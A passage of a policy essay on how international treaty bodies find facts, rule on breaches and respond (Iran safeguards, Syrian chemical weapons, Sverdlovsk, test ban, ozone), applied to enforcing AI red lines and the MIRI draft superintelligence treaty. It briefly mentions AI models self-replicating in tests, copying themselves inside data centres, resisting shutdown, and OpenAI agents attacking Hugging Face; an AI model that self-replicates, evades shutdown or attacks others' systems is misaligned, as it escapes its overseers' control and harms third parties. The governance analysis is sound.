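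Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June, according to the text of a later IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The Board had not authorised the attacks, and its finding probably did not cause them, since UN Geneva's article on the vote already mentioned rumours of an attack. The episode still damaged the IAEA. Alvira's *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (2026) describes how Iran turned on the agency politically and accused its director general of partiality. The strikes may also have achieved less than President Trump claimed. Davenport's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2025) reported early assessments that they had set the programme back by only months.

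The fact-finding then collapsed. By the end of June 2025, the IAEA (2025) had withdrawn all its inspectors for safety reasons. Iran later let some back to undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power plant, but not to the bombed ones. In November 2025, after the Board demanded full compliance, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The following June, the Board voted 21 to three, with ten abstentions, to order Iran to declare its remaining uranium (Dawn, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks*, 2026). The resolution (IAEA, 2026) also recorded that Iran had done nothing in 12 months to remedy the breach.

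The Board needed a separate resolution to report Iran to the Security Council, and did so 15 months after the finding (The Express Tribune, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*). Iran's ambassador replied that the airstrikes had made safe access "materially impossible" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*, 2026). A deputy foreign minister complained that the states behind the resolution had themselves disrupted the inspections and were using the disruption as a pretext.

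This is a fair complaint about the bombed buildings. Carlson notes that when a site becomes too dangerous to enter, the standard agreement requires the state and the IAEA to promptly arrange another way of checking it, and that a state refuses to cooperate only if it doesn't try in good faith to find one. But Iran also withheld updated written reports on its nuclear material, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), and writing those reports doesn't require entering the bombed buildings.

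The Security Council has done little since. Russia and China can veto any new sanctions, and on 17 September they vetoed a US draft that would only have extended the mandate of the experts who monitor the existing ones. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports 11 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a clause, known as snapback, to stop Iran's supporters on the UN Security Council from vetoing the return of sanctions. The old sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause in August 2025. Russia and China reject that step as invalid and maintain that the sanctions ended for good in October 2025. The clause did not remove the veto from the everyday work of applying sanctions, and the committee that oversees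 them has no chair and can do no work.

The Security Council discussed Iran on 27 October, and NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* linked the meeting to a largely symbolic referral. On 13 November the IAEA reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, correctly stressed that this does not prove Iran diverted anything. Iran had still not granted access to the bombed sites when the Board met six days after that report, according to Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

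The Board was still able to rule against the wishes of two great powers in 2025 and 2026, because it needs only a simple majority. If it had needed two-thirds of its 35 members, or 24 votes, only the February 2006 decision would have passed.

### Chemical weapons and the Syrian red line

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants. A member that suspects another of a breach can demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. No member has ever asked for a challenge inspection. Contested rulings need a two-thirds majority in either the Executive Council or the Conference,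 where every member has a vote.

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when its civil war began in 2011, so the treaty's procedures did not apply to it. The best-known limit on its chemical weapons came from President Obama, who told a reporter at a press conference on 20 August 2012 that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would cross a red line for the United States and change his calculus. He didn't specify how many weapons would count, how sure he would have to be, or what he would do. His own government would establish the facts, decide whether the line had been crossed and choose the response.

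The first test of Obama's red line was ambiguous. In April 2013 the White House told Congress that US intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that Syria's government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. In June it expressed high confidence and estimated that 100 to 150 people had died. The administration then promised the rebels more military support. Obama had drawn the line at the use of "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons, and small attacks arguably fell short of that, so he could still claim to be enforcing it.

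On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. The US government counted 1,429 dead, and other estimates were much lower. UN investigators under the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström were already in the city to look into earlier reports of chemical attacks. On 16 September they reported "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin rockets. Their mandate was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not who, so they named nobody. They published the rockets' design and the angles at which some had landed, which outsiders used to argue about where the rockets came from.

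By then the US government had made its own ruling, blaming President Assad's forces on 30 August. The next day Obama announced that he had decided on a military strike but would first ask Congress to approve it. Britain's House of Commons had just voted 285 to 272 against joining in, and Congress looked likely to refuse as well. On 4 September Obama said, "I didn't set a red line. The world set a red line." He had a point, because a 1925 treaty already banned the use of chemical weapons in war, and Syria had joined it in 1968. But states had never agreed on who would rule on a breach of that ban or who would respond to one.

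Russia and the United States then made a deal. Syria joined the Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. The threatened strike may have helped bring this about. The Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2118 and decided to impose measures, which could include sanctions or force, if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons again.

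Within months, someone used a chemical weapon again, this time chlorine. Syria did not have to give up chlorine because it is a common industrial chemical, but using it as a weapon is illegal. The OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission, which concluded in September 2014, with a high degree of confidence, that chlorine had been used "systematically and repeatedly" against villages in the north. Witnesses described helicopters, which only the government had, so diplomats could infer who was responsible. But the mission, like Sellström's team, had no mandate to assign blame, and no other international official had the authority to do so.

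In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Over the next two years, it blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State group for two mustard gas attacks. Its investigators graded their evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient. AI rulings could usefully include similar grades to show readers how sure the panel was.

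The Security Council never imposed the sanctions promised in 2013. In February 2017 nine of its 15 members voted for sanctions based on the mechanism's first findings, but Russia and China vetoed them. Russia vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate on 24 October, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report was due, and vetoed two more in November, the last of which would have added only 30 days. The mandate expired on 17 November 2017. Russia argued that the investigators had worked badly and had not visited the site of the sarin attack. The investigators had decided that a visit was too dangerous and would add little, so Russia's objection on that point was at least arguable.

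Supporters of attribution took the matter to the OPCW's Conference, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to give the organisation its own power to identify those responsible for chemical attacks, although Russia insisted that only the Security Council could do this. The new Investigation and Identification Team names a perpetrator if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" they were responsible, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. In 2020 it blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons involved. Syria did not do so, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions.

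This was a mild penalty for chemical attacks, and it came four years after them. Governments that wanted a stronger response had not waited for a ruling. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase three days after Khan Shaykhun, more than six months before the joint mechanism assigned blame. After an attack on Douma in April 2018, American, British and French forces struck within a week. In January 2023, the Investigation and Identification Team published its conclusion that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine on Douma.

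### Biological weapons and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a breach can consult it or complain to the Security Council, which may investigate. Diplomats spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch determined cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. Frontier AI developers could make the same objections to inspections of their models.

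In April 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), which had a military laboratory. The Soviet government, which had helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected an accident at a weapons plant and asked Moscow for an explanation in March 1980, but it made no formal complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

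Nobody had the authority to inspect the site, so the argument continued for more than a decade. Soviet doctors toured the United States in 1988 with autopsy material and defended the meat explanation. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long worked on biological arms control, found their account plausible. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly admitted that the military was the cause. Meselson took a team to the city, where the decisive evidence came from mapping where people had been. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, livestock had died further along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April 1979. He and his colleagues published these findings in *Science* in 1994 and concluded that the laboratory had released the spores. Some Russian officials have since returned to the meat explanation.

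The investigation needed only interviews, graves and weather records, so investigators could have settled the matter in 1979 if the Soviet government had admitted them. A US accusation was not reliable enough to replace an investigation. In 1981 the US government also accused the Soviet Union of supplying "yellow rain", a fungal poison, for use in Laos and Cambodia. Meselson and others later showed that samples of the yellow material consisted largely of bee droppings, and most scientists now doubt the charge. The US was right about the first accusation and probably wrong about the second, but the Convention had no body that could determine whether either was true.

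Russia finally used the complaint procedure in October 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. It proposed a commission of inquiry, but only China voted with it in the Security Council. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Most governments thought the charge was baseless, but the United States, one of the accused, and two of its allies still helped decide whether anyone would examine it.

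### Nuclear tests: data without a verdict

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a good system for finding facts. It provides for 337 stations and laboratories around the world, most of them already running, to monitor the ground, oceans and air for shock waves and the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. More than 20 seismic stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, although the explosion was less than a kiloton. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon that matched the test.

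The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's data centre in Vienna sends monitoring data to member states, but it isn't allowed to call an event a nuclear test. The treaty leaves that judgement to each state. This protects the technical staff from accusations that they have ruled against a government, and sharing the data lets small countries check the claims of large ones. In August 1997 American officials suspected that Russia had tested a weapon on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists with access to the recordings placed the event under the sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site, and the CIA accepted a few months later that it had not been a nuclear explosion.

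The arrangement works less well when the monitoring network detects nothing. In 2019 the head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was "probably" not keeping to a zero-yield standard, which bans any self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. Russia denied it. The network would not detect a small enough test, and the treaty bans nuclear explosions without defining them, so nobody outside the two governments could settle the question.

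Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an on-site inspection might establish whether a suspected explosion was nuclear. An inspection would need the approval of 30 of the 51 members of a future executive council, which would have 96 hours to decide. But the treaty enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring stations already operate provisionally, but inspectors have no legal right to enter a country until the treaty is in force.

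### The ozone committee

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Each member reports every year how much it has produced, imported and exported. If the figures exceed its limit, the treaty's secretariat, another member, or the country itself can bring the matter to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten member states. The committee asks for an explanation and usually negotiates a plan with dates and quantities. It then recommends a response to the annual meeting of all members, which decides, normally by consensus. The meeting can offer help, issue a caution, or suspend the country's privileges under the treaty, including some trading rights.

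A country may not help draft or adopt the committee's recommendation on its own case, even if it is one of the committee's ten members. In the UN Security Council, by contrast, Russia can vote on sanctions against itself.

Russia's case shows how the ozone treaty's procedure for breaches works. In 1995 Russia warned that it could not stop making CFCs by the deadline of January 1996. The Soviet Union had accepted the limits, but Russia's economy had shrunk and it couldn't afford to replace the factories. That December the treaty's members agreed to support international aid for the phase-out, on condition that Russia report regularly and restrict its exports of the chemicals. Russia objected to the trade restrictions, but the members adopted the decision anyway. Russia missed the deadline, and the members formally recorded its non-compliance at later meetings. Donor countries contributed about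 $19 million to close the factories, and production stopped at the end of 2000.

The procedure depends on honest figures, because the committee has no inspectors. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one of the chemicals, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although every country had reported an end to production by 2010. Air samples from South Korea and Japan led researchers to eastern China, where journalists and campaigners found foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11. The Chinese government carried out inspections and closed illegal producers, and emissions fell again within a couple of years. The members never formally found China in breach. The result was very good for the ozone layer, but it depended on scientists who happened to be measuring the air and on a government that chose to act.

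### How well the procedures would carry over to AI

| Regime | Who finds the facts | Who rules | Who responds | Where it broke down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | IAEA inspectors | IAEA Board, by simple majority | Security Council, subject to veto; the IAEA can withdraw help and suspend rights | Iran has kept inspectors out of bombed sites since June 2025, and the 2026 referral has produced no sanctions |
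| Chemical weapons | OPCW inspectors and its Fact-Finding Mission; separate teams name perpetrators | Executive Council or Conference, by two-thirds | The Conference can suspend rights; Security Council, subject to veto | Russia ended the joint mechanism in 2017; Syria lost its vote four years after the attacks |
| Biological weapons | Nobody, unless the Security Council orders an investigation | Nobody | Security Council, subject to veto | The Soviet Union denied the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak for 13 years |
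| Nuclear test ban | Monitoring stations; inspectors only once the treaty is in force | Each state for itself | Conference of members or the UN, once in force | Nine necessary states have not ratified; very small tests may escape detection |
| Ozone layer | Members report their own figures | Meeting of all members, advised by a committee of ten | The same meeting, with aid first and penalties later | Reported figures did not reveal illegal CFC-11 |

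Inspections work best when there is something to count. Before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The agency has not seen the material since, but it still knows what it is looking for. In AI, chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, since inspectors could register and track them. The weights of a trained model are much harder to account for, because a thief can copy them without leaving a shortfall, as stealing uranium would. Germs pose a similar problem, since anyone with a sample and the right skills can grow more, and governments never agreed on inspections for biological weapons.

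The test-ban network detects nuclear tests rather than counting weapons. That approach would suit red lines on behaviour, at least for attacks on other organisations' computers, since victims such as Hugging Face keep their own records. It would be of little use for red lines on capability, because a model that learns to copy itself inside a company's data centre produces no signal that other countries could detect, as the shaking from a nuclear test does.

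Private companies pose another difficulty because all five treaties bind states, which must then control their own firms through domestic law. This can work. OPCW inspectors routinely visit company-owned chemical plants, and China shut down the factories that were making CFC-11. But any ruling falls on the government. If an American developer crossed an AI red line, the question under a treaty modelled on these would be whether the United States had done enough to stop it, which is often harder to decide than whether the developer crossed the line. The US government might not have known, since OpenAI itself needed days to discover what its agents had done. The Syrian investigations offer a partial alternative. Two of the joint mechanism's six findings named the Islamic State, which no treaty bound, so an international team can evidently establish what a private group did. But the Islamic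 State had no OPCW voting rights to suspend, and an AI body that named a company would likewise need a government to impose a penalty.

The ozone procedure may suit breaches by companies best, because members can rule that a country has missed its limit without accusing its government of bad faith, and countries have a reason to report themselves. It would help a state that has joined an AI treaty but lacks skilled regulators. It would help much less when a company breaks the rule to stay ahead of a rival. Russia's CFC factories needed money to stop production, but funding would give frontier developers little reason to comply because they already have plenty of money.

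Existing bodies have a poor record on speed. The IAEA Board took 22 months to turn its director general's report into a finding in 2005, and 15 months to pass on its finding of 2025. The joint mechanism was faster, taking less than seven months for Khan Shaykhun. In Palisade's replication test, Claude Opus went from usually failing to usually succeeding within three months. An AI panel as slow as any of these bodies would usually rule on a model that its developer had already replaced.

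Rulings are slow partly by choice. States can set short deadlines, such as the 96 hours in the test-ban treaty and the 12 hours for challenge inspections. The challenge inspection is the better model for AI because it goes ahead unless a large majority objects, so a developer's government could not stop it by persuading a few allies to stall. But states have not used this power in almost 30 years, probably because each fears being the next target. An AI treaty could avoid that problem by making some inspections routine, so that they don't require an accusation.

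The hardest problem is that the United States and China would be both judges and parties, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese and both governments hold vetoes in the Security Council. If the Council had to approve the response to a breach, either government could protect its own companies, as Russia protected Assad. Vetoes can stop investigations as well as sanctions. They ended the joint mechanism in Syria and the expert panel on Iran, both of which only gathered evidence and reported. An AI treaty would therefore need to keep its investigators and their budget outside the Security Council's control. The 2018 vote that gave the OPCW its own investigation team shows that a large majority of states can do this over a great power's objection, as long as the organisation already exists and the great power stays in it.

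A majority vote can produce a ruling, but it does little to make a state comply. The IAEA Board has found states as different as Romania and North Korea in non-compliance, but never one of the five recognised nuclear powers, whose weapons its safeguards do not cover. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights, but not those of its ally Russia. Of the five regimes, only the ozone regime appears to have formally ruled against a permanent member of the Security Council that then complied. That member was Russia in the 1990s, when it was short of money, substitutes for CFCs were available, and donors paid about $19 million to help. The United States and China would each give up something they value far more by shelving a leading AI model, and neither could expect the other to compensate it.

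## Proposed international bodies and where governments stand

The most detailed published design for an AI treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI wrote in November 2025. It sets out the articles in treaty language, with a commentary on each, and specifies who would inspect, who would rule on a breach and what could happen to a violator. The declarations mostly omit these details. The design deliberately makes the United States and China the judges, although most of the companies likely to break its rules are American or Chinese. The researchers acknowledge that the political will to adopt such a treaty does not yet exist.

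### A draft treaty with a countable line

The draft bans superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define for legal purposes as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so their working rules limit the computing power used in training.

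| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The government reports the run in advance, with its code and data; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Less than 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |

The ban starts at a level of training compute well below that of today's frontier models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and California's SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26.

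Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at full speed, so they would have to run nonstop for two years to reach 10^24 operations. That would make it very hard to complete a banned run on an unmonitored cluster. But the same chips would pass 10^22 operations in about a week, so the approval requirement for medium-sized runs would be much easier to evade.

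Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. They estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could reach it without needing permission. They call the ban unfortunate but necessary. It would be much harder to police than the limit on computing, since inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

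If a developer exceeds the training limits without permission, the parties assume that it was trying to build superintelligence. An accuser would therefore have to show only that the training run took place, which is far easier than proving what a system can do or what its makers intended.

This simplicity means the draft covers only some of what the Beijing scientists were worried about. Its inspectors could pause a supervised training run that showed worrying behaviour. But people could keep using existing models, so an attack by one of those models, like the one on Hugging Face, would probably not breach the treaty.

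### Two judges, each with a veto

A Coalition Technical Body would do most of the fact-finding by tracking chips, checking training runs and testing models. Its director-general could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China. It would appoint the director-general, approve inspections of suspected sites and rule on violations. Both would have to agree before the Council could act, and either could veto a decision by the technical body.

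A country that suspects another of cheating would notify it and the Council. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the accuser could ask the Council to adjudicate and order a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the order. If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The article on disputes does not provide for an appeal.

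This Council could not be neutral when one of its own members was accused. The MIRI draft lacks the ozone committee's rule that keeps a country out of its own case, so China could block both a finding against a Chinese company and the inspection that would supply the evidence. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Convention's inspections go ahead by default, while theirs would need the consent of every Council member. They also compare their Council with the IAEA's Board of Governors, although no single member can block the Board.

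The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 created a similar body, a commission in which American and Soviet officials privately discussed suspected violations and settled several smaller complaints. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied that this was a breach until 1989. Rivals can evidently clear up misunderstandings in such a body, but this one gave them no way to settle a serious charge that one side refused to admit.

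The Council could act more easily against other countries, but those countries might not consider it fair. If it accused a European company of secretly training a large model, both judges would have companies that compete with the accused. The other parties would also have no vote on amendments, which take effect once the Council's members agree. The rivalry between the two judges offers some protection against false charges, since they would rarely have the same reason to bring one, but it would also let an ally of either judge escape a charge for a real breach.

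Scher and colleagues do not rely on the Council being impartial. They kept it small so it could respond quickly, and they think no AI treaty could work without both countries. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments, so each could reach its own conclusion. Any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project could take protective action without waiting for a ruling. The others would promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the Council would review it afterwards.

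This is a coherent plan for deterrence, but it leaves the Council with little to do in a dispute between the two countries that matter most. Each would judge the other from its own intelligence, roughly as the United States did when it accused the Soviet Union over yellow rain. A country that had launched a strike could also veto a later finding that the strike was unjustified, just as it could veto the original ruling.

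### Whether the draft is fast enough

The draft sets deadlines for the accused but none for the Council's ruling. If the accused took the full five days and the Council then agreed at once, inspectors could enter a suspected site after about six days. That would be very fast by the standards of existing treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the explanation alone.

A hidden data centre could still pass the limit of 10^24 operations before inspectors arrive. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that governments would find hidden sites with more than 10,000 H100 chips. A site with 10,000 of these chips, running at half its top speed, would perform about 5 × 10^18 operations a second and pass the limit in less than two and a half days.

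The procedure's slowness is less of a problem because Scher and colleagues set the limit far below the level they consider catastrophic, which gives the procedure time to work. The low limit is probably the best feature of the design, but it would also be the most burdensome, since the ban would stop a great deal of harmless training. Declared data centres would need the slow procedure less often, because inspectors would already be inside and the technical body could order a pause directly.

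### Judges who are not governments

Independent arbitrators would solve the problem of neutrality. Browne (2026), in *China's maritime playbook for AI*, describes how this worked in the South China Sea. The Philippines brought a case against China in January 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. China refused to take part, so the president of the Convention's tribunal in Hamburg appointed the missing arbitrators and the case went ahead. In July 2016 the panel unanimously rejected China's expansive claims. China's foreign ministry called the ruling "nothing but a scrap of paper", and a Chinese coast guard vessel was still firing water cannon at Philippine boats in July 2026.

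The accused could not block this panel or sit on it, a protection the MIRI draft lacks. But the ruling took three and a half years, and China ignored it. The Philippines did gain an authoritative statement of the law that other governments could cite. A ruling on an AI breach might be useful in the same limited way, for example to a country deciding whether to let a company's models into its market.

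The World Health Organization has a faster procedure. Its director-general can declare an international health emergency after hearing a committee of experts, without a vote by governments. In July 2022 the director-general declared mpox an emergency even though committee members opposed it nine to six. States probably tolerate this power because a declaration involves no accusation and brings only non-binding recommendations. An AI body could similarly let its chief scientist declare that a model had reached a dangerous capability, without deciding whether the developer was at fault. This would suit capability lines better than behaviour lines, because reaching a capability is a fact about the model, while behaviour lines use words such as "unduly" that already involve blame.

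Silja Vöneky, a law professor at Freiburg, suggests in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky* that the Antarctic Treaty could be another precedent. The treaty's main parties can send observers to inspect any research station at any time, without notice or a council's approval. This shows that inspections need not depend on a vote, though governments would be less willing to admit inspectors to AI data centres, which contain far more valuable secrets than polar stations.

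Vöneky thinks international lawyers could turn any agreed red line into rules with few loopholes, and that only the political and social will is missing. The MIRI draft supports her view on procedure, but she may be too optimistic about definitions, at least if the politicians who agree on a line mean different things by it.

### Is restraint rational?

Several lawyers have argued that such will could emerge. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, responded to the warnings from technology executives in September by calling for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. In November, Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argued that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. The sequel, Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*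 (2026), covers constraints that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

Whether restraint is rational for a government depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is and how much it trusts its rival. In an example with invented numbers, two countries each gain 6 units if both hold back. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other gains 2. If both race, each gains 5. But if one or both race, a catastrophe occurs with probability *p*, in which case both countries lose 90 and gain nothing.

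If its rival holds back, a country that races can expect 10 × (1 − *p*) − 90 × *p*, or 10 − 100*p*. Holding back would give it 6 units, so racing is worse only if *p* is above 4%. If its rival races, racing is always better, because the risk of catastrophe is already there and holding back only means falling behind. A country should hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival is doing the same.

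| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Confidence needed that the rival is holding back |
|---|---|
| 1% | No level is enough |
| 5% | 74% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 25% | 10% |

On these numbers, Martin and Kelly's conclusion holds for governments that take catastrophe seriously. Inspections and reliable rulings matter most in the middle of the range. A government that puts the risk at 5% would need good evidence about its rival, which a treaty body could supply, but one that puts it at 1% would race even if the inspections were perfect. Much of the disagreement about institutions may therefore be about the size of the risk, which a better-designed council would not settle.

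### UN bodies and the network of institutes

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research in an annual report that has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel could report, for example, that many models can replicate themselves. But it has no right to test a company's model, and finding that a particular developer had crossed a red line would go well beyond its mandate.

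The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the subject and the co-chairs summarise the discussion. At its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said that "if AI is to be powerful, it must be governed", according to Common Dreams' *AI 'Must Be Governed,' Says UN Chief, Sounding Alarm Over Killer Robots*. His main concern was weapons that select and kill people without human control, which he wants international law to ban.

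UN diplomacy on autonomous weapons is a discouraging precedent for AI red lines. In Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traces the discussions to 2013, when a UN human rights expert raised the issue. Thirteen years later there is still no treaty, and negotiations recently suffered another setback. Scores of countries want a binding ban, but the United States, Russia and Israel have resisted negotiating one, Common Dreams reports. A ban on these weapons is easy to state, and campaigners have worked on it for far longer than on a red line against self-replication. But a red line against models that cannot be shut down could be easier to agree on, because no government wants such a model, while armies do want autonomous weapons.

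The international network of AI safety institutes, launched in 2024, works more directly with the evidence. Its founding members were the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The institutes have tested models jointly, partly to find out why different laboratories get different results, which any future panel would need to know. But the network is a technical forum and cannot rule on anything, and most of its members cannot even compel a developer in their own country to hand over a model.

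### The September call and what it means to convene

In an appeal dated 21 September 2026, the leaders of some governments asked companies for transparent safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and asked governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

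The power to convene states is much weaker than the power to rule on a breach, because an institution can call a meeting without deciding whether anyone has broken a rule. The states that attend may argue, ask for information or leave without agreeing on anything. Reaching a capability threshold is also not necessarily a breach, as the release of Astra showed. When OpenAI declared that model Critical, an institution of this kind could have called governments together within days to discuss what to do next, and not necessarily whether OpenAI had done wrong.

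Even so, someone has to decide that a model has crossed a threshold before calling the meeting, and the leaders did not specify who. If the institution's staff decided, they would be making a limited ruling, much as the head of the World Health Organization does. If any state could demand a meeting, nobody would have to rule, but governments could use the meetings to make accusations, as Russia did at the Security Council over laboratories in Ukraine. An automatic trigger would be a compromise. For example, the institution might have to call a meeting within 48 hours if two national institutes independently reported the same result. No official would then have to accuse a powerful country, though the institutes would need access to the model.

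The first signatories led or represented 20 countries and the European Commission. They included:

- the heads of government of Norway, Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia and Singapore;
- the presidents of Finland, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan;
- the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council was on that list, nor were India, Japan, South Korea or Brazil. The text stayed open for others to endorse, and more than 30 political leaders had done so by the end of October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The original signatories could set up an institution without the United States and China, but most of the models that reached its thresholds would belong to companies based in non-member countries.

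In a commentary summarised by PYMNTS, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose a way round the vetoes in Washington and Beijing. Middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would combine their markets, and a company would have to meet agreed safety requirements to sell there, including testing before release and independent audits. The coalition would also have a response to breaches ready, which the September leaders did not propose. The AI Act already gives the EU a version of this power.

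The plan depends on countries that have so far shown little sign of acting together. Four of the six candidates just named were not among the first signatories in September. The coalition would also need a single body to rule for all its members, or companies might face contradictory decisions in different countries. Refusing market access does little about a model that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI did with the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

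### The American and Chinese positions

The US government has repeatedly rejected binding international rules. Two days after the launch of the Global Call in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' efforts at "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the UN panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay against. An executive order in June 2026 combined AI innovation with security but rejected "overly burdensome regulation", according to Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026).

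The US government's main reason is its fear that binding limits would hold back American companies while China advanced under a different system. Mail & Guardian also reports that some political and technology leaders suspect the companies calling for rules of wanting to entrench their own position or have their executives act as gatekeepers. The suspicion is reasonable, since OpenAI could comply with a licensing system much more easily than a small rival could. But it is a better argument against letting the leading companies write the rules than against having rules at all.

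China has publicly been more supportive of international institutions. In October 2023 its government supported discussions within the UN on an international body to govern AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. President Xi courted developing countries at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. But China's leaders were not among the first signatories of the September call, and they favour bodies that they would help to shape. In the Mail & Guardian's view, China has strategic reasons to resist rules that others have written.

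Browne is more pessimistic. He wrote in August that there was no prospect of the United States and China agreeing to anything like arms control for powerful models, because China would see it as containment. He thinks China aims to supply developing countries with open models and make them depend on its technology. He is a columnist interpreting Chinese policy from outside, but his view fits China's reaction to the South China Sea ruling. It also suggests a practical obstacle to the MIRI draft. A freeze on training would preserve both countries' positions. Scher and colleagues worry that it would cede America's lead, but Chinese leaders could equally fear that it would make that lead permanent.

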